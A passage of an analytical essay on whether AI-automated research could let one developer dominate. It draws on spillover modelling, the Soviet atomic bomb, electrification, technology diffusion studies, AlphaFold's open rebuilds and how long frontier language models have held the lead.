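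METR, however, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic and no convincing sign that one would slow progress over the next year. That counts against the strongest version of the objection, that extra AI labour is useless without extra chips. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The company was also still increasing its computing power at the time, and nobody has yet observed AI speeding up AI research on a fixed number of chips.

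If experiments limit how fast research goes, a project's share of the world's chips matters more than how early it automated its research. This would favour a few rich companies over everyone else, but not necessarily one of them over the others.

### Two firms with the same loop

Ord mentions that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a single winner more likely. But most models of this process, including his and Tadepalli's, include only one developer, so they can't be used to predict whether the rival catches up.

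The following simple calculation adds a second developer and shows how the assumptions interact. It doesn't come from any of the published models. Firms A and B have the same number of chips, leave all research to AI and improve their software continuously, with r at 2. On its own, A would take 12 months to double its total research. B's software is as good as A's was four months ago.

The firms may also learn from each other through papers, departing staff or each other's products. Economists use the term "spillover" for knowledge that helps a competitor free of charge. The table gives the quality of A's software as a multiple of B's when a fixed share of each firm's research also counts towards the other's total.

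| A's total research | No spillovers | 20 percent spills over | 50 percent spills over |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Twice as much | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Four times as much | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Eight times as much | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Without spillovers, B stays exactly four months behind, but four months comes to represent more and more progress, and A's software ends up more than five times as good as B's. If 20 percent of each firm's research reaches the other, the gap still widens, though much more slowly, and would eventually level off at about 14 to 1. If half does, the two firms converge.

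For firms that start close together, the gap closes if the share that spills over exceeds (r − 1)/(r + 1). This threshold is a third when r is 2 and 9 percent when r is 1.2. When r is below 1, the relative gap shrinks even if the firms share nothing, because the leader's lead in months corresponds to less and less progress.

A single winner therefore requires returns well above 1 and a leader that can keep most of its discoveries to itself. For that winner to be the firm that started first, the follower must also not have many more chips. If B had twice as many as A and neither learned from the other, B would draw level after four months and then pull away.

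The illustration assumes that A learns as much from B as B does from A. In practice, a leader has often already made the follower's discoveries, so it learns less, and the follower would catch up with an even smaller spillover. The calculation also holds each firm's chip supply fixed, but a leader might buy up the chips its rivals need.

Anthropic evidently believes that its methods would help others. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that publishing what drove the speed-up risked handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Such secrecy slows a dangerous race, if it works,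 and also makes a lasting lead for Anthropic more likely.

Unless returns are high, secrecy would have to be very good to keep two closely matched firms from converging. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, an r of 1.89, the firms would converge if about 31 percent of each firm's research reached the other. With Tadepalli's figure of 1.07, between 3 and 4 percent would be enough.

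## The atomic bomb and electric power, two histories of diffusion

The United States built the atomic bomb at guarded military sites and tested it in July 1945, but secrecy preserved its monopoly only until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Electric power was never a secret. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but American factories took about forty years to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. The obstacles rivals face in copying a technology differ from those users face in adopting it, and both affect how long a leading AI project could keep research to itself.

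### How the Soviet Union caught up

American planners had counted on a longer monopoly. Raymond Franck, a US Air Force colonel, writes in the foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) that the policy of containing the Soviet Union assumed the Soviets were about a decade away from a usable weapon. American intelligence came closer in 1946, when it estimated that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

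The Soviet Union had good physicists, who read the same journals as everyone else. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a way of calculating how much material an explosive chain reaction needs. He and Otto Frisch used it to show that a bomb would take only kilograms of enriched uranium, and their memorandum started the British project. The Leningrad physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton used the same paper to arrive at a figure of ten kilograms, as the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German invasion of 1941 stopped their work before they could publish it.

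Stolen documents did little for the Soviet bomb project until the country's leaders wanted a bomb. In October 1941 a spy's copy of a secret British report reached Moscow. It concluded that 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb, which would take two or three years to build. Moscow did nothing. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, but in early 1945 it still had only about a thousand people. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*, reports that Soviet leaders felt no urgency even on the eve of the American test. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

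The most useful intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to experiment with. Fuchs told them that its atoms tend to split on their own, which complicates the design of a bomb, and he described in detail the plutonium bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb copied that design. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He suggested promising ideas at seminars, which they credited to his remarkable intuition, and let them do the research themselves.

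People with different interests give similar estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, said one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The Spy Who Changed Everything* (2017). Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, also said one to two years, in the November 1950 newspaper story *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the atomic spies combined. A CIA book review gives espionage much more credit, calling the 1949 test "the direct result" of Soviet infiltration. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, which imply that the Soviets would have had a bomb by about 1951 without any spies.

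The American government also gave information away. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released the Smyth Report, an official history that described the project's laboratories, its production sites and the basic physics of the chain reaction, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to protect technical details but thought the general picture would come out in the newspapers anyway. His critics answered that a rival most needed the general picture, including which ways of making bomb material had worked. The Soviet Union soon had a careful Russian translation, which included a sentence the Americans had cut from their second edition, about by-products that had nearly stopped their reactors from running. The estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union don't include any time the Smyth Report saved.

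The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, which neither the spies nor the report could supply. It had to build reactors, chemical plants and an entire uranium industry, and in August 1945 it didn't know where it would get the ore. Soviet geologists found large deposits in the part of Germany that their army occupied once they looked seriously, although Groves had claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Soviet investigators had also found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. He had originally promised a bomb in 1947, but the project had several setbacks, including problems that closed the first plutonium reactor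 for a year.

The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb of the American type in November 1955, three years after the first American test. Nick Bostrom put the gap between the two countries at only nine months, but this understates it, because the Soviet device tested in 1953 got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union already had the mines, reactors and laboratories, and it had put the physicist Andrei Sakharov to work on the hydrogen bomb while his colleagues were still working on the first atomic bomb.

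### Why the monopoly did not bring dominance

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from making its own. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would give him political leverage. Stalin was determined to deny him that leverage, and told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten "people with weak nerves". Holloway thinks Stalin saw little immediate danger, because the United States was sending its soldiers home and did not want another war. The Federation of American Scientists also concluded that the West was not inclined to use its advantage for risky expansion, let alone a preventive war.

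The United States had made three bombs by the summer of 1945 and had exploded all three by 9 August. A monopoly on a design has little military value until factories have produced many weapons. Officials who expected the monopoly to last ten years also had little reason to force a confrontation in the first four.

A lead in AI could be more useful to its owner than a lead in atomic weapons. An AI company can use its best model to build the next one, whereas a bomb can't help design a better bomb, and the company can benefit from its lead without threatening anybody. The American monopoly covered only the bomb itself, and Soviet physicists continued their nuclear research. Because each side kept its results secret, the two countries duplicated much of each other's work. If several AI companies hide their methods, they may also repeat one another's research for years.

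Stealing an AI model would save a rival more work than Fuchs saved the Soviet Union. Fuchs supplied a design, and Soviet engineers needed four years to make the plutonium and build the bomb. A stolen model is the finished product, and copying the file takes almost no work. But to run 300,000 copies at once, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, the thief would need roughly as many chips as OpenBrain.

Chips may be easier to control than uranium was. Groves failed to control uranium because it turned out to be fairly common. A country that can't buy or smuggle advanced chips has to learn to make them. A government that controlled the chip supply could therefore limit what a rival did with a stolen model, perhaps for much longer than Groves managed to limit the Soviet Union. Such control would be less effective if the rival could do the same work with fewer chips.

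### Forty years to electrify the factory

The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Both figures took about twenty more years to reach 50 percent.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove a whole production line. History News Network describes the buildings as many floors stacked around the engine, with all the drive belts running at the same speed. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine but kept the rest of the system, so the work changed little. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that factories began to give each machine its own motor in the 1920s. Managers could then arrange the machines in whatever order suited the work and stop one without stopping the others.

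David attributes the delay to the money owners would have lost by replacing a steam-powered factory that still worked. The delay was therefore rational, and better motors would not have removed it. Steam had also been slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that these gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

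David (1989) used the electric motor to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s, but warned that the comparison would have many limitations if taken very literally. One that matters for AI is that a factory owner had to buy a motor for every machine, whereas a company can give all its staff a new AI model overnight, as long as somebody has the chips to run it.

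### How long technologies take to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied how 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

Many countries have no reliable record of when a technology arrived, so the economists infer the date from the growth in its use. Use rises steeply in the first years and then settles into steadier growth. If growth is still slowing quickly in one country but has already steadied in another, the technology probably reached the first country later.

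*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
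| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Across the whole sample, a technology invented a hundred years after another takes about a third as long to reach countries. Solar power is an exception, partly because Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon solar cell, decades before solar power was cheap. The averages are also less certain than they look, since only 57 percent of the estimates were both plausible and precise enough to use.

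The short lag for 4G is a poor guide to how quickly AI will change research, because the 4G data measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. By a comparable measure, a new language model reaches much of the world within days, over phones and computers that people already own.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies do, although they use 4G more than advanced economies. A university can get access to an AI model the day it is released and still lack the instruments and trained staff to test its suggestions.

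### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same kinds of reasons, and call it a "normal technology". They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives an example from law, in which building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. In his summary slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sets out what limits the speed of each stage and compares AI with the electrification of factories. He cites a survey in which about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

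Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of their essay, they argue that each advance in AI must wait until the previous one is widely deployed, because developers need to learn from real use. If they are right, most fast takeoffs are ruled out, because a leading project could not race ahead on its own when its next model depended on how quickly customers changed their habits.

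The critique raises the possibility that an AI that becomes extremely good at some tasks will also acquire general skills, and will then need much less feedback to learn other tasks. AI research is a particularly awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor because developers can use their own models. Anthropic's staff can use a new model the day it finishes training. If METR is right that AI has helped the company nearly double its pace, that gain didn't depend on law firms or factories adopting AI. The stronger claim is more convincing for medicine or engineering, where a model's mistakes may show up only when people try to use its designs.

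Even if AI spreads slowly, it may not be normal in other respects. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

Another reply is that AI can do part of the adopting itself. An AI agent can connect a company's old databases, rewrite its software and draft new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Suppose a hospital laboratory needs 30 months to adopt an AI system, 12 for software and 18 for new equipment, training and official approval. If AI does all the software work in a week, adoption still takes about 18 months. The reply is therefore strongest for research done entirely on computers, and much weaker for work that depends on machinery or regulators.

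*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. That is much faster than the electric motor spread, but the survey counts a firm as a user even if AI does very little of its work, while David's figures measured the share of factory power that came from motors.

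Large companies are adopting AI agents faster, but without clear financial results so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent. The gains also shrink before they reach customers in software, which should be the easiest industry for AI to reorganise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. So far, AI has not removed the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

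Slow adoption could still leave more of the world's science to one company. If outside laboratories take ten years to reorganise around AI and the company that develops it takes one, that company will do most of the research that depends on AI for years, even if it sells the same model to everybody.

### Proposals for one national project

Governments could also concentrate AI research deliberately, as the United States concentrated bomb research in the Manhattan Project. Davidson and Hadshar examine the case for merging all Western efforts to build human-level general AI into one project. They find it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good.

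The first argument for a merger is that companies in close competition may neglect safety to stay ahead, while a single project would have no Western competitor to beat. It could also pool the companies' chips, much as the American president does for OpenBrain in the second ending of *AI 2027*. If this lengthened the lead over China, the project could slow down at the most dangerous point. Security might improve too, because a government would have fewer systems to protect and could apply its own strictest standards.

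Davidson and Hadshar question how much of this would happen. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and competition can also encourage companies to publish safety research or expose faults in a rival's systems. A merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by merging its own projects, or by trying harder to steal the Western model. The history of the atomic bomb supports both worries about China. The Soviet Union turned a small laboratory project into a national priority after Hiroshima, and the Manhattan Project lost its bomb design to spies even though the army ran it.

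Their main objection is that one project would concentrate too much power. No other Western developer would have the expertise to notice if someone secretly made the AI loyal to a small group, and a government so closely tied to the project might be unable or unwilling to restrain it. A coup would be easier for people who controlled the only advanced system. The rest of the world would probably also get worse access to AI, because the project wouldn't have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors.

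Losing that access would matter a great deal to scientists. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. If it did, thousands of laboratories might still choose their own research questions. But the government could later withdraw its permission, and the laboratories would have no other supplier of comparable models in the West.

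They acknowledge that a merger could lengthen the Western lead if China lacked the computing power to respond. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to that case, because Soviet geologists found the uranium their country lacked within about a year. Building a competitive chip industry would probably take China much longer, and in that time one Western project might do far more research than the United States could do in its four years as the only country with the bomb.

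## AlphaFold, a scientific AI system that others rebuilt

In November 2020 Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, could predict the shapes of proteins far better than anyone else, using its program AlphaFold 2. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and its function depends on that shape. Scientists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA. Working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Within six years other groups had rebuilt AlphaFold's next version, and Alphabet had stopped sharing its best system.

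### A lead that DeepMind gave away

The Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, shows how large AlphaFold's lead was. The organisers send competing groups the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public. The groups have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, and the organisers then compare those predictions with the experimental results.

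The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the real structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent gets about 84. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

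Until 2016 the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* lists the 2020 ranking totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains that the ranking uses z-scores, which measure how far a group stands above the average entrant. The totals therefore don't mean that AlphaFold 2 was 2.6 times as accurate. On the hardest proteins, AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80 and the next best models below 60, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. This means AlphaFold 2 got most of the details right, while its rivals got only the overall shape.

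DeepMind ended this lead itself in July 2021, eight months after the contest, by publishing the program's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost every human protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that only 35 percent of human proteins had previously had an entry in the public archive of experimental structures, and that many of those entries covered just a fragment. A year after the release, the free database held more than 200 million predictions. Baker's group built its own system, RoseTTAFold, but the release makes it impossible to say how long rivals would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 without DeepMind's help.

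Some academics still worried about depending on one company. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist now at Columbia University, had asked in 2018 whether industrial laboratories would do the best research and leave academics the less important work. In 2021 he co-founded OpenFold, a project to reproduce AlphaFold's advances openly. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that drug companies paid for much of the computing because they didn't want to rely on Google. In return they got early access to the models and a say in what the project worked on, while everyone else got the finished models, the code and the training data.

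### Copies of AlphaFold 3

The worry proved reasonable. AlphaFold 3, released in spring 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind at first kept the trained model to itself. Its head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's wish to pursue drug discovery through another subsidiary, Isomorphic Labs. Scientists can now download the model for certain non-commercial uses if DeepMind agrees.

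These terms limit what other researchers can do with AlphaFold 3. *Blitz* (2026) presents a way to run both AlphaFold 3 and an open rival, Boltz-2, faster, but its developers plan to release only their version of Boltz-2. In *BioEmu2* (2026), Gastegger, Foster and colleagues at Microsoft left AlphaFold 3 out of a comparison of leading models because of its licence.

Several groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3, including Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. Voss (2026), in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design*, reports that OpenFold3 followed in October 2025, about a year and a half after AlphaFold 3. By May 2026 the open alternatives roughly matched AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how small molecules attach to proteins, according to Buntz (2026) in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*. Boltz-2, which scientists at the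 Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped develop in 2025, also predicts how strongly a drug will bind, which AlphaFold 3 does not. *DCFold* (2026) describes a model derived from Protenix that comes close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy with far fewer computational steps.

The copies differ greatly on harder tests. In July 2026 the company Aureka released an open model called OpenDDE. Its technical report, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), compares open models on 164 newly published structures of antibodies attached to their targets. A prediction counts as a success if it gets the contact between the antibody and its target at least roughly right.

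| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenDDE | 66.4% |
| ESMFold2 | 51.0% |
| Protenix-v1 | 50.0% |
| Boltz-1 | 25.0% |
| OpenFold3 | 21.9% |
| Chai-1 | 16.7% |

Aureka ran the test, so its own model's score deserves more caution than the order of the others. On two further sets of antibodies, where the comparison included AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2 was the strongest of the earlier models. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, reported on ESMFold2 in May 2026, so an open model had overtaken AlphaFold 3 on this kind of problem within about two years.

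How well Boltz-2 compares with AlphaFold 3 depends heavily on the test. Isomorphic Labs (2026) found that its own new system made 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3, and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2, on 334 difficult antibody structures. These figures imply that AlphaFold 3 made between eight and nine times as many as Boltz-2, which supposedly rivals it. Isomorphic has an interest in the result, but a company choosing a tool for antibodies would want to know it.

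### Why rivals could rebuild it

Protein structures were the most expensive ingredient in AlphaFold, but DeepMind got them for free. Since the 1990s, researchers who want to publish a protein structure have had to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It holds about 130,000 unique proteins, so at $100,000 each the experiments would cost around $13 billion to repeat. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2, credits much of the field's earlier progress to the archive's growth and the rapid growth of genetic sequencing. DeepMind didn't own this data and couldn't stop others from using it.

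The teams that rebuilt AlphaFold also learned from one another and from DeepMind. OpenDDE's training data includes AlphaFold predictions from the free database, structures that the OpenFold3 team released, and a selection of data from Protenix. DeepMind had described both AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 in detailed journal articles, so the other teams knew which design worked before they started training.

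Training was cheap by AI industry standards. OpenDDE took about 414,000 hours of graphics-chip time, according to Aureka (2026). At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would cost roughly $1 million, and 400 chips could finish the work in about six weeks. OpenFold needed several million dollars' worth of computing, a large sum for a university but a small one for a drug company.

Finally, every group could see how far behind AlphaFold it was, because anybody can score a predicted protein structure against the experimentally measured one.

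Rivals trying to rebuild a general AI research system would have much less to work with than AlphaFold's rivals had. They could read the same published papers, but scientists don't have to deposit their failed experiments, or their reasons for choosing one project over another, in a public archive. The leading companies hide their methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, and training a frontier model costs far more than $1 million. There is also no set of correct answers for choosing a good research question, which would make it harder for rivals to measure their progress, though the leader would have the same difficulty in training its system. Rivals could still train on the system's answers, much as OpenDDE's developers used AlphaFold's predictions.

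The comparison has another limit. Like the atomic bomb, AlphaFold 2 couldn't design its own successor, so DeepMind's lead never fed on itself.

### What AlphaFold did for research

Isomorphic says that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database. They include the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells join in zebrafish. Her team knew of an essential protein on the egg but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that it and two other proteins form a complex that does the recognising. They confirmed this by experiment and published the result in 2024. Pauli chose the question and didn't need DeepMind's permission to pursue it.

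User numbers don't measure whether research as a whole changed. If AlphaFold had replaced experiments, fewer new experimental structures would have appeared after its release in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline. Scientists weren't just finishing old projects, since by the end of that period more than 60 percent of deposits came from data collected after the release.

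Experiments remain useful partly because AlphaFold's predictions contain mistakes. Hill and Stein cite a comparison by Terwilliger and colleagues of about 100 structures, in which AlphaFold had clearly misplaced about 10 percent of the amino acids whose positions it predicted with very high confidence. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know how that shape changes when a drug attaches to the protein.

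The predictions made some experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. The quickest method starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold's release, researchers could use this method for just under half of the proteins that resembled nothing in the archive. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, researchers who solved such proteins this way started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

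To measure the effect on other biology, Hill and Stein divided 546,646 proteins into those that already had an experimental structure in 2021, for which a prediction added little, and those that had none. Publications about the proteins without structures rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the others, and the difference had reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Papers about the proteins without structures were also about 50 percent more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it a likely cause. The result shows a shift in what biologists study, but doesn't measure how much biology grew overall. The preprint *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* found a similar shift towards neglected genes in 248,191 papers.

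Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug research. They saw no significant change in published tests of whether small molecules bind to the newly predicted proteins, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of these tests private. A protein's structure is of limited use to a drug company until someone has worked out whether the protein matters in a disease.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, reached a more enthusiastic conclusion about experiments. Its study covers 5 million publications, patents and other records, and compares AlphaFold's users with similar researchers before and after the users adopted it. Google DeepMind (2025) reports the main finding, that users submitted over 40 percent more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and the report. The group also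 describes its findings as inconclusive.

A 40 percent gain among users could still leave the total looking flat. If a fifth of laboratories each produced 40 percent more, the total would rise by only 8 percent, which is easy to miss in a count that varies from quarter to quarter. The users might also have increased their output without AlphaFold. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu (2026) showing that the most productive structural biologists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, and matching researchers on their past records may not remove this difference.

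Yu also found that AlphaFold widened the gap in citations between well-known and lesser-known researchers. But Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that it helped researchers at lower-ranked universities, whose share of papers in top journals rose. Both findings could be true, since a good scientist at a lesser-known university may benefit more than her colleagues there. The free database clearly reached laboratories outside the leading centres, but the evidence that it made laboratories more equal is mixed.

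### A successor that nobody outside can use

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published results for its drug design engine, IsoDDE, but kept the system private. AlQuraishi called it a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold 4, but added that "we know nothing of the details". Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the 27-page technical paper gives little idea of how to achieve similar results.

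IsoDDE's most impressive result concerns drugs unlike those in its training data. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) describes the test, Runs N' Poses, which contains 2,600 examples of small molecules attached to proteins. IsoDDE succeeded on 50 percent of the hardest examples, more than 26 percentage points above AlphaFold 3, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026). The next day a competitor, Deep Origin (2026), congratulated Isomorphic on "catching up" and claimed to have presented comparable results in August 2025. Deep Origin's statement is advertising, and Isomorphic's figures are also self-reported. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated them.

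An open model, OpenDDE, came close to matching IsoDDE on antibodies within five months. IsoDDE got about 76 percent right on FoldBench, a public test set, and AlphaFold 3 got 48 percent. OpenDDE's developers report 70.0 percent, which would close nearly four-fifths of the gap between the two. The scores come from separate runs, so small differences mean little. Aureka claims "IsoDDE-level" accuracy in the summary of its technical report but acknowledges a remaining gap later in the report.

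| Leading system | Open system that followed | Time between them | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | AlphaFold 2's own code, July 2021 | 8 months | The same system |
| AlphaFold 3, spring 2024 | OpenFold3, October 2025 | About 18 months | Roughly equal on standard small-molecule tests, according to Buntz |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 | 5 months | About 76 percent against 70 on FoldBench antibodies |

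OpenDDE's result also bears on a dispute about whether IsoDDE's success depended on private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private structures, so outsiders couldn't tell how much those structures had contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data had been essential. OpenDDE supports Corso, at least for antibodies, because its developers trained it on experimental structures from before September 2021. The question is still open for small-molecule drugs. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes a free release of 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached, which adds to the public supply.

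The table probably understates the current gap. Isomorphic said in February that it had other versions of IsoDDE, including some that use different data for work with its partners. It has kept developing the system since, but outsiders can compare their models only with the scores it chose to publish. It can also pay for experiments that an open project can't, having raised $2.1 billion in May and another $5 billion in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). If the gap is widening again, people outside the company may not find out until its next report.

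Meanwhile, the best system, IsoDDE, serves far fewer people. A biochemist like Pauli could look up any protein in AlphaFold's database, but Isomorphic uses IsoDDE for its own projects and those of its partners, which include Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. None of Isomorphic's own drug candidates had reached a human trial by August 2026, and in November the company was still preparing for its first.

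## Frontier language models and how long a lead lasts

AlphaFold and IsoDDE do one kind of science. A general language model can write software, attempt proofs and plan experiments, so a company that stayed far ahead in language models would come much closer to doing the world's research alone. Judging by the models that outsiders can test, no company has stayed that far ahead for more than a year.

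### The copying of GPT-3

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier used case studies of nine similar models to study how quickly others matched it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but published nothing about it for another year. No one shared the trained parameters of an equally good model with outsiders until 23 months after GPT-3's publication, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers for non-commercial use in May 2022. Meta's paper *OPT* (2022) explains that researchers had found such models hard to study because the companies that offered access to them didn't share the trained parameters.

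*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) found that the first models like GPT-3 came from researchers making small changes to existing methods, and that none of those models reached the public. Deliberate copying and open release became the main way such models spread only with OPT-175B. The biggest obstacle was a shortage of computing power. According to *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (Cottier, 2022), the cost of reproducing GPT-3 fell significantly in two years, as chips became better value and other groups published their methods and software. Even so, only well-funded companies and partnerships that included them had built anything comparable.

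Later models had open counterparts sooner. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that Meta's open model Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable open reasoning model, four months later.

### First place since 2023

Epoch AI has used its Capabilities Index, which draws on more than 50 tests, to work out which model led on each day since March 2023. GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 first place changed 17 times, and the median stay was about seven weeks. These were the six longest:

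| Model | Developer | Reached first place | Days in first place | Developer of the next leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | Anthropic |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 | Google |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 | OpenAI |
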